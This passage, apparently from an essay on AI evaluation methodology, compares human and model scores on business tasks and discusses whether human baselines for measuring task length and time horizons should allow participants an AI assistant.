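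| Summarize customer calls | 45%, 74% | 64% |
| Find policy violations | 43%, 66% | 35% |
| Make slides | 43%, 64% | 70% |
| Handle airline bookings | 56%, 68% | 61% |
| Answer questions about customer records | 51%, 70% | 65% |
| Help bank customers | 9%, 21% | 9% |

The people averaged 58% and the model 54%. This gap could easily be chance, since only two people did each task and their scores differed from each other by at least 12 points on six of the seven tasks. The model's average also covers only three successful builds per task, so counting any failed builds would have lowered it. Counting only successes also makes METR's human times too short.

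The people also had a different tool. When Opus 5, a newer model, was told to test and improve its work, switching from AppSci-Agent to Claude Code raised its main score on the benchmark from 44.7% to 59.1%, so the tool alone could account for a 4-point lead. For another part of the study, the researchers ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Code without a person, and those results would make a closer comparison.

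People were clearly better at finding out what the business user wanted. They obtained 83% of the relevant requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Opus 5, the best model on this measure. The assistant may have suggested some of their questions, but Opus 4.8 working alone obtained far fewer requirements.

There is a good case for letting participants use AI in such a baseline. Many engineers now use it every day, so banning it would mean testing them under conditions they no longer work in. A ban is also hard to enforce when people work remotely for hours, as METR's discarded attempts show. An employer considering an AI system also needs to know whether it does better than staff who already have an AI assistant.

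If people can use an AI assistant, the baseline depends on which one they use. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

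If METR based its task lengths on people working with an AI assistant, this eight-hour task would become a 4.4-hour task when the assistant improved. The same change across the whole collection would shorten every model's time horizon, although no model had become less capable. Anyone reporting an assisted baseline therefore has to name the model and the tool, and the baseline goes out of date when people switch to better ones.

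Results from assisted people also can't be used as a baseline for people working alone, because if assisted people outperform a model, the assistant may be the reason. If the model outperforms them, it would probably outperform unassisted people too, unless the assistant made them worse at the task.
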